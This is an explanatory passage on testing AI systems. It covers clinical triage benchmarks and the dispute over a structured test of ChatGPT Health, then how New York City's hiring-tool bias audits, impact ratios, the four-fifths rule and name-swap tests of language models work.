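Zhang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: Benchmarks Cannot Establish Deployment Readiness of Clinical AI* that benchmarks should only be used to identify candidates for further testing. They point out that some models with top benchmark scores have failed at seemingly related clinical work, while others with modest scores have helped patients. They think deployment should require evidence such as prospective studies, which follow a system's results as staff or patients use it.

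Alaa and colleagues would rather improve the benchmarks, because most researchers can't put a model into a working hospital, but anyone can run a benchmark and repeat someone else's test. They propose that hospitals compare public benchmarks with their own records and publish only how well each benchmark predicted results on those records, so that no patient data leaves the hospital. Developers could then use benchmarks validated by hospitals similar to their customers. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) adds that without well-designed benchmarks, nobody can tell whether a poor clinical result reflects the model or the measurement.

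Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, estimated how much of the drop in chatbots' accuracy with real users a better benchmark could predict. They reanalysed a randomised trial in which chatbots identified the relevant condition 95% of the time on their own, but members of the public using them did so only 34% of the time. Replacing doctors' descriptions with ones written by patients accounted for 12 points of the drop, and moving from a single message to a conversation accounted for another 19. A benchmark could include both changes, so it could in principle have revealed about half of the 61-point drop in advance.

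The other 30 points depended on what people did with the chatbot's answers, which a benchmark of conversations can't measure. Raman and colleagues warn that these figures come from one trial and may not apply elsewhere.

How much a benchmark can prove therefore depends on what happens after the system answers. A hospital that uses software to assign billing codes to its notes may get most of the evidence it needs by testing the software on a large sample of its own recent notes with carefully checked codes. A triage chatbot's advice helps only if the patient understands it and acts on it, so Zhang and colleagues are right about the chatbot, however good the benchmark is.

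Their argument also complicates screening, because if models with modest scores sometimes help patients, a hospital that tests only the top scorers may discard the best one. Some evidence suggests that rankings are stable enough to be useful. *Rethinking How We Evaluate Methodological Progress in Health AI* (2026) found that rankings of prediction algorithms largely carried over from randomly generated tasks to clinically meaningful ones, and between two datasets. But MedQA put about a quarter of the pairs in Kim and Yoon's analysis in the wrong order. A hospital would do better to use a benchmark to reject clearly weak models and then test several of the rest on its own cases than to buy the top scorer.

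## Testing whether the question format changes the result

A hospital that tests a chatbot on its own cases still has to decide how to ask the questions and score the answers. A dispute over ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched for consumers in January 2026, showed that these choices can greatly change the error rate.

### The test of ChatGPT Health

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ChatGPT Health within days of its launch. The researchers wrote 30 clinical scenarios, each in two versions. One version gave only symptoms and medical history, and the other added findings such as laboratory results and vital signs. Three physicians independently chose the right level of care for each of the 60 cases and agreed closely. For half the cases, they accepted either of two neighbouring levels.

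Each vignette had 16 variants. The patient was Black or white and a man or a woman, did or did not mention an obstacle such as lack of insurance, and did or did not add a misleading remark, such as a friend saying it was nothing serious. That made 960 messages, each sent in a new conversation. The prompt required the chatbot to use only the information in the message and to reply with a short explanation, one letter from A to D and a confidence rating. It had to choose a letter even if it would normally ask a question.

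The table shows the results for the 30 vignettes with a single correct level.

| Correct level | Vignettes | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: monitor at home | 8 | 128 | 35% | – | 65% |
| B: see a doctor within weeks | 8 | 128 | 93% | 6% | 1% |
| C: see a doctor within 24–48 hours | 10 | 160 | 77% | 1% | 22% |
| D: go to the emergency department now | 4 | 64 | 48% | 52% | – |

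The 52% made the news, for example in Medical Economics' *ChatGPT Health missed half of medical emergencies in first independent safety test* (2026).

Where two triage levels were acceptable, the misleading remarks clearly affected the advice, which differed from the chatbot's usual answer in 32 of 240 responses with a remark and 8 of 240 without one. In a statistical model comparing variants of the same vignette, the odds ratio was 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6). But 30 of the 32 changed answers were still medically acceptable, and only 21 of all 40 changes were towards less urgent care. Where only one level was correct, the remarks had no significant effect on under-triage.

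Ramaswamy and colleagues also tested whether the service showed people with suicidal thoughts its "Help is available" banner, which links to a crisis line. The banner appeared for only four of 14 vignettes. In one vignette, about a man who had thought of a specific method, it appeared in all 16 responses when he gave only his symptoms and in none of the 16 when he also gave normal laboratory results.

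The senior author, Nadkarni, said in Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) that the banner alerts were "inverted relative to clinical risk". The study's supplementary tables are better evidence that the banner was unreliable than that it was inverted. It appeared in 16 of 96 responses to people with active suicidal thoughts and a method in mind, and in 23 of 96 responses to those without a method, with all 23 coming from a single scenario.

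Race and sex had no significant effect, but the test could easily have missed one. The chatbot under-triaged Black patients in 19 of 112 responses and white patients in 16 of 112. Those figures are compatible with a rate for Black patients anywhere from about eight percentage points lower than the rate for white patients to 14 points higher. Ramaswamy and colleagues acknowledge this, but they also describe the service as showing "resistance" to such biases, which a result this uncertain can't establish.

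### Where the 52% came from

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes about two illnesses: an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood of someone with diabetes.

| Vignette | Under-triaged |
|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with test results | 13 of 16 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 15 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 |
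| Diabetic ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 |
| Total | 33 of 64 |

Mount Sinai's announcement mentioned the 60 scenarios and 960 interactions, but not that the main figure was based on two illnesses. Healthcare Brew (2026) wrote that the chatbot didn't send patients with diabetic ketoacidosis to hospital, although it sent them there in 27 of 32 responses.

After a peer reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, Ramaswamy and colleagues tested four more textbook ones: stroke, a severe allergic reaction, meningitis and a tear in the aorta. ChatGPT Health got all 128 responses right. Adding these to the original 64 would lower the under-triage rate from 52% to 17%. Neither rate is an estimate of how often the service misses real emergencies, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

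The 64 responses are also weaker evidence than 64 separate cases. The 16 responses to one vignette all concern the same illness, so they tend to be right or wrong together. Statisticians measure this with the intraclass correlation, ρ. It is 0 if responses to the same vignette are no more alike than responses to different ones, and 1 if they are all identical. With *m* responses to each vignette,

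design effect = 1 + (*m* − 1)ρ.

Dividing the number of responses by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent cases. If ρ were 0.5, for example, the design effect would be 1 + 15 × 0.5 = 8.5, and the 64 responses would be equivalent to about 7.5 independent cases. The 95% confidence interval around 52% would then run from roughly 22% to 80%, compared with about 40% to 63% for 64 independent cases. The counts in the table suggest that ρ was about 0.6, although four vignettes give only a rough estimate.

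More variants would hardly have helped. If ρ is 0.5, even 1,000 variants of each of the four vignettes would provide only as much information as eight independent cases. Asking once about each of 64 different emergencies would have taken no more queries and given a far more precise rate, but physicians would have had to write all 64.

Repeating each vignette does suit the study's other purpose, testing whether a friend's remark or a patient's race changes the advice, because each vignette serves as its own comparison. Ramaswamy and colleagues accounted for the clustering of responses by vignette in those tests. Their analysis of the chatbot's confidence ratings, in the published peer-review file, shows why that matters. Confidence averaged 79% for correct answers and 76% for wrong ones, a difference that looked highly significant. When they compared only responses to the same vignette, they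 found no significant relationship between confidence and correctness.

In *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026), the chatbots reported high confidence in their answers for all 23 emergencies they under-triaged. A tester therefore can't count on confidence ratings to identify dangerous answers.

### The objection to the format

OpenAI spokesperson Brianna Bower told Healthcare Brew that the study was "a misleading reflection of its performance in real-world scenarios". According to Medical Economics, the company said it designed the service for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. It added that only a limited number of people had access and that it was still working on safety before a wider release.

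A peer reviewer made a similar point before publication and suggested letting the chatbot answer freely. Ramaswamy and colleagues kept the lettered answers because anyone can score them the same way, and acknowledged the limitation in the paper. They had not tried any other prompt. They also argued that the service was unlikely to do better in practice, because real patients give less complete information than a vignette does. But in a real conversation a chatbot can ask for missing information, which their prompt did not allow.

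In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested how much the format matters, beginning with 17 new scenarios that language models had written under a physician's direction. Five models chose the right triage level 70.1% of the time when they answered natural messages freely and 63.6% of the time under exam-style constraints.

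The gap between formats was large on one asthma case, which each model answered 25 times in each format. When the models had to pick a letter, Gemini 3.1 Pro never recommended emergency care, GPT-5.2 recommended it four times and Gemini 3 Flash six times. In free text, all three recommended it every time. Two Claude models recommended it every time in both formats.

They then ran the 60 original vignettes through six models, and the advantage of free text disappeared. A physician checked the versions they had rewritten in a patient's words, and two language models graded the free-text answers.

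| Patient's message | Answer | Correct, all 60 vignettes | Under-triage, four emergency vignettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original wording | Letter and explanation | 81.8% | 17% |
| Original wording | Free text | 80.6% | 35% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | One letter | 84.4% | 21% |
| Rewritten in a patient's words | Free text | 78.7% | 50% |

Every free-text answer to the rewritten emergencies that counted as under-triage was graded C, meaning see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The models typically told the patient with symptoms of ketoacidosis to check glucose and ketones immediately, see a doctor the same day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't check them. The graders had instructions to score the main recommendation and ignore the conditions, but they did not always agree on which recommendation was the main one. For this vignette,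 one grader counted three of 12 answers as emergency advice and the other counted six.

A keyword search suggested that 60% of all the free-text answers gave similar advice, making emergency care depend on something the model didn't know. A patient who follows this advice may reach hospital within the hour, while one who only remembers "see a doctor" may wait until morning, and a single-letter answer can't distinguish these outcomes.

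In an earlier version of the paper, Fraile Navarro and colleagues attributed triage failures to format, "not model capability". After the second experiment, they changed this to "not only model capability" and withdrew the general claim that natural conversation restores performance. They also note that each format produced a separate answer. The scores may therefore reflect differences in advice as well as in grading.

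Free text doesn't shift scores in a consistent direction, so a tester can't simply correct for it. Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, ran the same vignettes on three small open models. Free text raised the accuracy of one by 17 points and lowered that of another by 10. The third lost 7 points, which could be chance. The models' internal states indicated whether a case was an emergency equally well in both formats. The strongest signs of a difference between formats appeared where the models chose their answers.

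### What the replication leaves standing

Fraile Navarro and colleagues tested general models rather than ChatGPT Health. These models lacked the instructions and safeguards that OpenAI adds to its product, so the team could not check the crisis banner. They also used only the variant with a white man, no misleading remark and no obstacle to care. ChatGPT Health had under-triaged one of the four emergencies in that variant, so their 17% should be compared with one in four, not 52%.

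Their emergency rates are just as imprecise because they come from the same four vignettes. Their main significance tests also treat answers to the same vignette as independent, which makes small differences, such as 78.7% versus 81.8%, look more certain than they are.

Some of ChatGPT Health's failures are hard to attribute to the question format. When laboratory results were included, it under-triaged ketoacidosis in five of 16 responses. The six models in the replication recommended the emergency department for that patient every time, even when they had to choose a letter. Misleading remarks can do more harm than the original study found. In a side test with the original prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 recommended emergency care for the two symptom-only emergencies in 13 of 16 variants without a remark and three of 16 with one, while GPT-5.2 recommended it in all 32.

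The reference answer for asthma is also in dispute. The physician co-author who checked the replication's grading did not think the asthma patient clearly needed the emergency department. Among 15 contested answers, this physician's own choice of care fell within the benchmark's accepted range less than half the time. Medical Economics reports that Ramaswamy told NBC News any doctor would send the asthma patient to the emergency department. If asthma did not count as a clear emergency, the original under-triage rate would fall to five of 32, or 16%.

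One physician is not enough to overrule three who worked from published guidelines. But asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 missed emergencies, so the 52% figure depends heavily on who is right. Ramaswamy and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to the replication.

Other tests suggest that models do under-triage breathing problems, some more than others. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, a blinded study of respiratory questions, found that ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged 8% of high-risk cases, Gemini 3.5 Flash 16% and Grok 4.1 22%. These rates are also imprecise because each is based on only 50 high-risk responses.

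### Checks for a tester

A hospital should test the same cases in several formats and give most weight to the one its patients will use. If its app shows patients one of four coloured buttons, a forced-choice test is realistic. If patients chat freely, the test needs free-text answers and follow-up questions. Fraile Navarro and colleagues suggest writing the patient's replies in advance, so that a chatbot can ask for a glucose reading and get one before it gives its final advice. They call this the most important experiment still missing from research, including their own.

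Evaluators should spend most of their budget testing different emergencies rather than variants of a few, and they should report the number of separate cases as well as the number of responses.

Clinicians should read a random sample of the answers without knowing which model wrote them or what the automated grader decided. The sample should include answers on which the graders agreed, since two graders can make the same mistake. They should count answers such as "go now if your ketones are high" separately from answers such as "see a doctor tomorrow".

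Testers should publish their prompts, cases, answers and grading instructions. Ramaswamy and colleagues released their vignettes, prompts and responses, which let others rerun the test and trace the 52% to four vignettes. Testers should also date their results. Ramaswamy and colleagues ran the textbook emergencies more than two weeks after the main test, and they acknowledge that OpenAI may have changed the model in between.

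## Measuring group disparities in a hiring tool

Most audits of hiring tools compare how often people from different groups get through, and New York City has written a version of this comparison into law. These audits don't count errors, because nobody knows which rejected applicants would have been good at the job, whereas doctors can often agree on which patients needed an ambulance.

### The calculation New York City requires

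The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) bars employers from screening candidates with an automated tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results. The city's final rule specifies the calculations for the audit.

If a tool passes or rejects people, the auditor calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number who move forward divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group.

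| | Applied | Passed | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 200 | 60 | 30% | 1.00 |
| Women | 200 | 42 | 21% | 0.70 |

Women in this example pass 70% as often as men. At the men's rate, another 18 of them would have got through.

Many tools give scores instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor calculates each group's scoring rate, the share of its members who scored above the median for all applicants. The impact ratio compares these rates. The ratio can miss a large disparity if the employer reads only the highest-scoring applications. Suppose 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, so the impact ratio is 1.00. If the employer interviews the top 20 applicants and 16 of them are men, women get interviews a quarter as often as men.

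The auditor has to do the calculation three times: for sex, for race and ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Hispanic women. The combinations can reveal disparities that the first two calculations miss. If a tool passes 50 of 100 white men, 30 of 100 white women, 30 of 100 Black men and 50 of 100 Black women, the pass rate is 40% for men, for women, for Black applicants and for white applicants. But white women and Black men each have an impact ratio of 0.60.

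Combined groups are often tiny. In one of the city's examples, seven of 17 Native American women pass, which gives them an impact ratio of 0.79. One more pass would have raised it to 0.90. The auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data, but must explain why. The auditor must still publish the group's size and its selection or scoring rate, so a reader can work out the missing ratio.

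The 2% limit is a poor guide to whether a group is too small to judge. Another of the city's examples has only 168 applicants, so a group of four Pacific Islander men is large enough to be included. With 100,000 applicants, an auditor could exclude a group of 1,900.

Audits must normally use historical data, which are records of the tool's use on real candidates. An employer may use test data, such as invented applications, only when there are too few records for a "statistically significant" audit. If it does, the summary must explain where the test data came from. The rule doesn't specify how many records are enough.

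It also sets no minimum impact ratio. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.70 and go on using the tool.

### The four-fifths rule and statistical significance

The usual threshold for adverse impact, which means that a procedure disadvantages a group, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law on job discrimination, and three other federal agencies adopted the guidelines in 1978. Under the version in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate is generally evidence of adverse impact. The women's ratio of 0.70 is below that threshold.

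The guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can still count as adverse impact if it is significant both statistically and practically, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. If a larger difference is based on small numbers and could be due to chance, it may not count.

To check for chance, an auditor can compare the two selection rates with a *z*-test:

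*z* = (*p*₁ − *p*₂) ÷ √[*p*(1 − *p*)(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)].

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two groups' selection rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of applicants in each group, and *p* is the selection rate for the two groups combined. If both groups had the same chance of passing, *z* would be above 1.96 or below −1.96 about one time in 20. Auditors usually call a result outside that range statistically significant.

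| Men who passed | Women who passed | Impact ratio | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 of 200 | 42 of 200 | 0.70 | 2.1 |
| 6 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 0.67 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 of 10,000 | 4,800 of 10,000 | 0.96 | 2.8 |

In the second row the ratio is slightly worse than in the first, but the evidence is much weaker. If one more woman had passed, the ratio would have been 0.83. In the third row the gap is almost certainly real, but it is only two percentage points. The ratio measures how large a disparity is, and *z* measures how hard it is to explain by chance, so one can easily indicate a problem when the other does not.

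With few applicants, the four-fifths rule raises many false alarms. If a tool gives everyone a 25% chance of passing, and 20 men and 20 women apply, one sex's pass rate will fall below four-fifths of the other's about 65% of the time. With 200 of each, this still happens about 20% of the time. *Modeling the Behavior of the 4/5ths Rule for Determining Adverse Impact* reports the same problem in simulations, and finds that adding a significance test removes many of the false alarms.

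It is just as easy to miss a real disparity. If a tool's true selection rates are 30% for men and 21% for women, a significance test on 20 men and 20 women will detect the difference only about one time in ten. An employer with few applicants therefore can't treat a non-significant result as proof of fairness. *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, written soon after the guidelines appeared, warned that the rule could lead to large errors in both directions.

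An auditor can avoid much of this confusion by publishing a confidence interval for the ratio. For the 400 applicants in the first row, the 95% interval runs from about 0.50 to 0.99. For the 40 in the second, it runs from about 0.22 to 2.0, so the tool might heavily favour either sex. The city's intersectional tables need particular care because they compare up to 14 groups with whichever one did best. That group may have done best partly by chance, which would make all the others look worse than they should.

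The ratio also depends on how selective the employer is. A gap of nine percentage points gives a ratio of 0.70 when the selection rates for men and women are 30% and 21%, but 0.90 when they are 90% and 81%. In the second case, women are almost twice as likely as men to be rejected (19% compared with 10%), but the tool still passes the four-fifths rule.

### The rule's uncertain legal standing

The guidelines interpret Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans job discrimination based on race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that looks neutral disadvantages one group more than others. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) explained how this applies to AI, but the agency took the document off its website in January 2025.

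The Trump administration has since rejected the guidelines. In June 2026 the Justice Department published the Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), which concluded that the guidelines are unconstitutional because they push employers to make decisions by race to avoid being sued. The federal government's personnel office then removed references to the guidelines from its hiring rules, effective 31 July, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026).

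The EEOC planned to issue its final withdrawal of the guidelines in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), though dates on such agendas often slip. Withdrawal would not repeal Title VII, so applicants and state agencies could still bring disparate-impact claims. Applicants are already suing the software company Workday over its screening tools. Courts might also keep using the guidelines' methods, because they have relied on them for decades.

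New York City's requirement is a local law, so it doesn't depend on the guidelines either, but its race and sex categories come from an annual report that large employers file with the EEOC. The commission voted two to one on 8 December 2026 to end that report, according to NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026), so the city may have to write its own list of categories.

### People and problems missing from the ratio

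A tool that picked applicants by lottery would be useless for identifying qualified ones, yet with enough applicants its impact ratio would be close to 1.00. A vendor can also adjust a tool until it reaches the threshold. Raghavan and Kim (2026) point out that courts use statistical tests to decide after the fact whether a practice needs closer scrutiny, whereas developers use the same tests as targets when they build a model.

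The city's required calculation leaves out age and disability. An auditor could easily add age bands if the employer had applicants' birth dates. Disability is harder because many applicants don't disclose it, and a tool may treat people with different disabilities very differently. Software that scores recorded speech, for example, might work well for a wheelchair user and badly for someone with a stammer. An average for all disabled applicants could hide that difference, so the auditor has to test the tool for particular disabilities. The auditor also has to check whether applicants can get an alternative assessment.

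**People who never applied** don't appear in the selection rate. Suppose the employer in the first example advertises mainly to men, and only 50 women apply instead of 200. If 15 of them pass, their selection rate is 30% and the impact ratio rises from 0.70 to 1.00, but fewer women pass than before. To notice this, the employer needs figures on who saw the advertisement and who started an application without finishing it.

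**Missing data** can also change the result. The rule requires the auditor to report how many people the calculation left out because their sex or race was unknown. The city's first example leaves out 250 people and gives Black applicants an impact ratio of 0.84. If 50 of the 250 were Black applicants who did not pass, and the other groups' selection rates stayed the same, the ratio would fall to about 0.75. The auditor can publish a range of ratios based on different assumptions about the excluded people's sex, race and results.

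**Pooled data** can hide a disparity at one employer when another has good results. Under the city's rule, an employer may use an audit based on several companies' records if the employer contributed its own records or has never used the tool.

| | Men who passed | Women who passed | Women's rate ÷ men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer A | 50 of 100 | 30 of 100 | 0.60 |
| Employer B | 200 of 400 | 220 of 400 | 1.10 |
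| Together | 250 of 500 | 250 of 500 | 1.00 |

Employer A could publish the bottom row. Pooling helps when each company has too few applicants to analyse alone, but the auditor should also show each employer's results, or at least the lowest ratio among those with enough data. The same applies to different jobs at one company.

A selection rate can also combine the effects of the tool and the recruiters. The city's rule counts people "selected for an interview after use of" a tool, so a biased ranking may look fair if recruiters overrule it. An auditor should calculate the ratio separately for the tool's output and the final decisions.

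### Checking that the tool measures what the job requires

A low impact ratio does not prove that a tool is unlawful. Under Title VII, once applicants show that a hiring practice causes a disparity, the employer can defend the practice as job-related and consistent with business necessity. The applicants can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative that would cause less disparity.

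The guidelines let an employer show that a test is job-related through content, construct or criterion validity, the same three kinds used for benchmarks. The employer could ask applicants for a translation job to translate a page (content), test for a trait the job needs, such as patience (construct), or compare test scores with later job performance (criterion).

How much of this the law requires is now in dispute. The Office of Legal Counsel counts 34 "essential" items of documentation for a criterion study alone and argues that employers should not have to produce them, because hiring practices are presumptively job-related. In its view, only practices with no plausible connection to the job would create liability. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, disagrees in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*. She thinks civil rights law should still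 require evidence that a screen measures what the job needs, because AI tools can reject qualified people for reasons that even the employer can't explain. Whatever the courts decide, an employer has its own reason to want that evidence, since it is paying for a tool that is supposed to find better workers.

In a straightforward criterion study, an employer scores applicants, hires some and checks a year later whether the high scorers did better. This can make a useful tool look weak because there is no performance data on rejected applicants. Suppose scores and performance have a correlation of 0.5 among all applicants, and both follow a bell curve. If the employer hires only the top fifth by score, the correlation among those hired will be about 0.26, because their scores vary much less than those of the full applicant pool.

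Statisticians can correct for the narrower range of scores among people who were hired, but they have to assume that scores relate to performance in the same way among people who were turned away, which may be wrong. For example, managers may hire a few low scorers because they know from other information that these people are excellent. When those hires do well, the tool looks worse at predicting performance than it is.

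Testing current employees is quicker but has a similar flaw, because they have already passed one selection process. They may also try less hard on a test when their job doesn't depend on it. An employer can do better by collecting applicants' scores for a few months and hiding them from recruiters, so that the tool doesn't affect who gets hired. Better still, it can hire a small random sample of applicants who meet the basic requirements. That is expensive, and impossible for some jobs, which is why the retailer in the earlier example settled for random interviews.

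The auditor should also check the measure of performance. If supervisors give women lower ratings for the same work, a tool that gives women lower scores will appear to predict performance accurately. Sales figures or error counts may be fairer, provided everyone gets similar customers and shifts. The auditor should then check whether men and women with the same score perform equally well. If women with a score of 60 do as well as men with 70, the tool underrates women, and the employer can't justify the disparity by pointing to the overall correlation between scores and performance.

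### Tests with matched applications

A low impact ratio also doesn't show why a group does badly. The tool may react to race or sex itself, or the groups may differ in experience. A matched-application test separates these explanations by using applications that are identical except for one signal of race or sex, usually a name.

Economists first used these tests, which they call correspondence studies, on human recruiters. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, sent about 5,000 résumés to employers in Boston and Chicago. Résumés with distinctively white names got callbacks 9.7% of the time and those with distinctively Black names 6.5%, an impact ratio of 0.67. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large US Employers*, sent more than 80,000 applications to 108 large companies and found a smaller gap, about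 two percentage points.

Software makes such tests much cheaper. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reuses names from both studies to test large language models on about 6,000 real job postings. For each posting, it builds four sets of matched profiles, with schools and past employers that suit the area and industry. The names in each set vary by race and sex, which gives 48,048 pairs that differ only in whether the name is a man's or a woman's.

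An auditor should first submit exactly the same résumé several times, because a language model may score it differently each time. Any effect of the name has to be distinguishable from that variation. The auditor then compares scores within each pair of résumés that differ only in name, so that differences between jobs and between the original résumés cancel out.

The results of such tests on language models conflict. In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan (2024) tested three models that rank documents by how closely they match a job description. They used more than 500 résumés and 500 job descriptions in nine occupations. The models significantly favoured white-associated names in 85.1% of the comparisons and female-associated names in 11.1%. These figures are shares of statistical tests, so they don't mean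 that a white applicant had an 85% chance of beating a Black one. A tiny advantage can be significant in nearly every test if the sample is large enough.

*Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, by An, Huang and colleagues (2025), had five chat models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score about 361,000 résumés for entry-level jobs. Among candidates with similar qualifications, the models scored women higher and Black men lower. The researchers estimated that these differences could change a candidate's chance of being hired by one to three percentage points.

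In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With simple prompts, an instruction to avoid bias could appear to eliminate it. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10%, interview rates differed by up to 12% between demographic groups. Wherever there was a bias, it favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men.

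These results are compatible, because the three teams tested different tasks. Ranking documents by similarity differs from asking a chat model for a score, and Karvonen and Marks showed that the prompt alone can create a bias. An employer can't assume that "AI" favours any particular group, or that a vendor's test of the model applies to the finished product. Developers have since replaced most of these models, so the employer needs to test the version it uses.

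Effects of this size may not show up in the city's audit. If a tool passes 30% of one group and bias lowers another group's rate from 30% to 27%, the impact ratio is 0.90, well above four-fifths. Among 100,000 applicants from the second group, the bias would still keep 3,000 from passing.

An average can also hide effects that cancel out. If a name raises some scores by ten points and lowers as many others by ten, the average difference is zero, even though the name may determine who reaches the shortlist. An auditor should therefore measure both the average change in score and how often changing the name moves someone across the cut-off. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examines one place where effects could cancel out in this way, the résumé summary that a model writes before the hiring decision.

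### Whether changing a name imitates a real applicant

A name can suggest class, age or religion as well as race. *How Black Are Lakisha and Jamal?* (Gaddis, 2017) found that people were less likely to recognise a name as Black if it was more common among the children of highly educated Black mothers. A test that uses only the most recognisable names may therefore measure a reaction to race and class together. It also provides little evidence about the many Black applicants whose names don't reveal their race.

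Using many names reduces the risk that the result depends on one unusual name. *Bias in the Tails* uses 320 first names, 40 for each of eight combinations of race and sex, taken from lists based on voter and mortgage records. It treats the groups as the race and sex that a name signals, not as people's true identities.

A name-swap test misses other differences between real applicants, however well the names are chosen. For example, women are more likely than men to have a career gap for childcare. A tool that penalises gaps would give "Emily" and "Greg" the same score if their résumés were otherwise identical, but it would still reject more women. The impact ratio can reveal that problem, and a validation study can help decide whether the penalty is justified. Conversely, a tool could score applicants differently because of their names and still have an impact ratio of 1.00 if the group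 it penalised happened to have stronger applicants.

Some vendors delete names before scoring, so a name swap finds nothing, but the tool still receives other signals of group membership, such as a women's college, a church or a neighbourhood. Glazko, Mohammed and colleagues (2024) tested signals of disability in *Identifying and Improving Disability Bias in GPT-Based Resume Screening*. They added disability-related achievements, such as a scholarship and a leadership award, to a CV and had GPT-4 rank it against the original. The CV with the added achievements should have ranked first, but did so in only a quarter of 60 trials.

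The most realistic test starts with the employer's own past applications, after the applicants' identities have been removed. The auditor can change several signals of group membership, separately and together, and run every version through the whole product with the employer's settings and job description. The changes have to be plausible, because a résumé that combines a man's name with a women's college may get a low score for looking like a mistake.

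## Judging mandatory hiring audits by their record

Pymetrics and HireVue chose to have their tools audited. Since July 2023, Local Law 144 has required some New York City employers to do the same, which makes it the first large test of whether compulsory audits work. Its record so far is weak because few employers have published audits and outsiders usually can't tell whether the rest are breaking the law.

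### Who has to do what

The law puts its duties on the employer or employment agency that uses a tool, not on the company that made it. The employer must commission a yearly audit and publish a summary. It must also notify applicants who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool. The notice must name the qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess and let applicants request an alternative process, but the employer can refuse the request unless another law, such as disability law, requires an alternative (Wright et al., 2024, *Null Compliance*).

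New York City can fine an employer up to $500 for a first violation and up to $1,500 for each later one. Its schedule of standard fines starts at $375. Each day that an employer uses a tool in breach of the law counts as a separate violation, so skipping the audit could lead to fines of up to about $547,500 a year. Fines for missing notices could add to that.

Whether an employer has these duties depends on how much it relies on the tool. The city's rule applies if the employer uses only the tool's output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. For example, a retailer needs an audit if it gives the software's score a weight of 40% and an interview and a work sample 30% each. Another retailer renting the same software does not need one if it lowers the score's weight to 30% and gives the interview and work sample 35% each.

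### Searching for the audits

In the autumn of 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students search for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students checked 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each one's website and its LinkedIn and Indeed pages. They found audits from 18 employers and notices from 13. Even among the 267 employers with an open job in the city, only 14 had posted an audit.

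Most employers in the sample had recently hired Cornell graduates or offered popular internships, so the study provides little evidence about shops and warehouses. The list also included employers whose audits the researchers had already found in a pilot, which probably raised the count.

The other 373 employers had not necessarily broken the law. Some may not use a hiring tool, or may use one that they think falls outside the law. Others may have emailed their notices to applicants, and the students didn't apply for any jobs, so they could not see those notices. But an employer may also be unaware of the law, still looking for an auditor, or hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". The 5% who published audits is not a compliance rate, because an outsider can't count the employers that should have complied and didn't.

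Asking the employers did not settle the matter. Only 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The replies also revealed two audits that the students had missed.

### What the published audits contain

*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger search, covering July 2023 to early November 2024. It found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool and position. The search took hundreds of hours because the city keeps no central register, and some employers had replaced old audits with new ones at the same web address.

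Of those audits, 53% had at least one impact ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. Wright and colleagues counted ratios rather than audits, and only nine of the 386 in their reports were below 0.8. Both findings can be true because a full audit has about 20 ratios that could fall below 0.8. If each had a 2.5% chance of doing so, independently of the others, about 40% of audits would contain at least one. Some low ratios will be due to chance. None of the low ratios that Gerchick and colleagues found came from comparing men with women; all involved race or combinations of race and sex.

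Many of the audits were too incomplete to show whether a tool was fair.

| Problem | How common |
|---|---|
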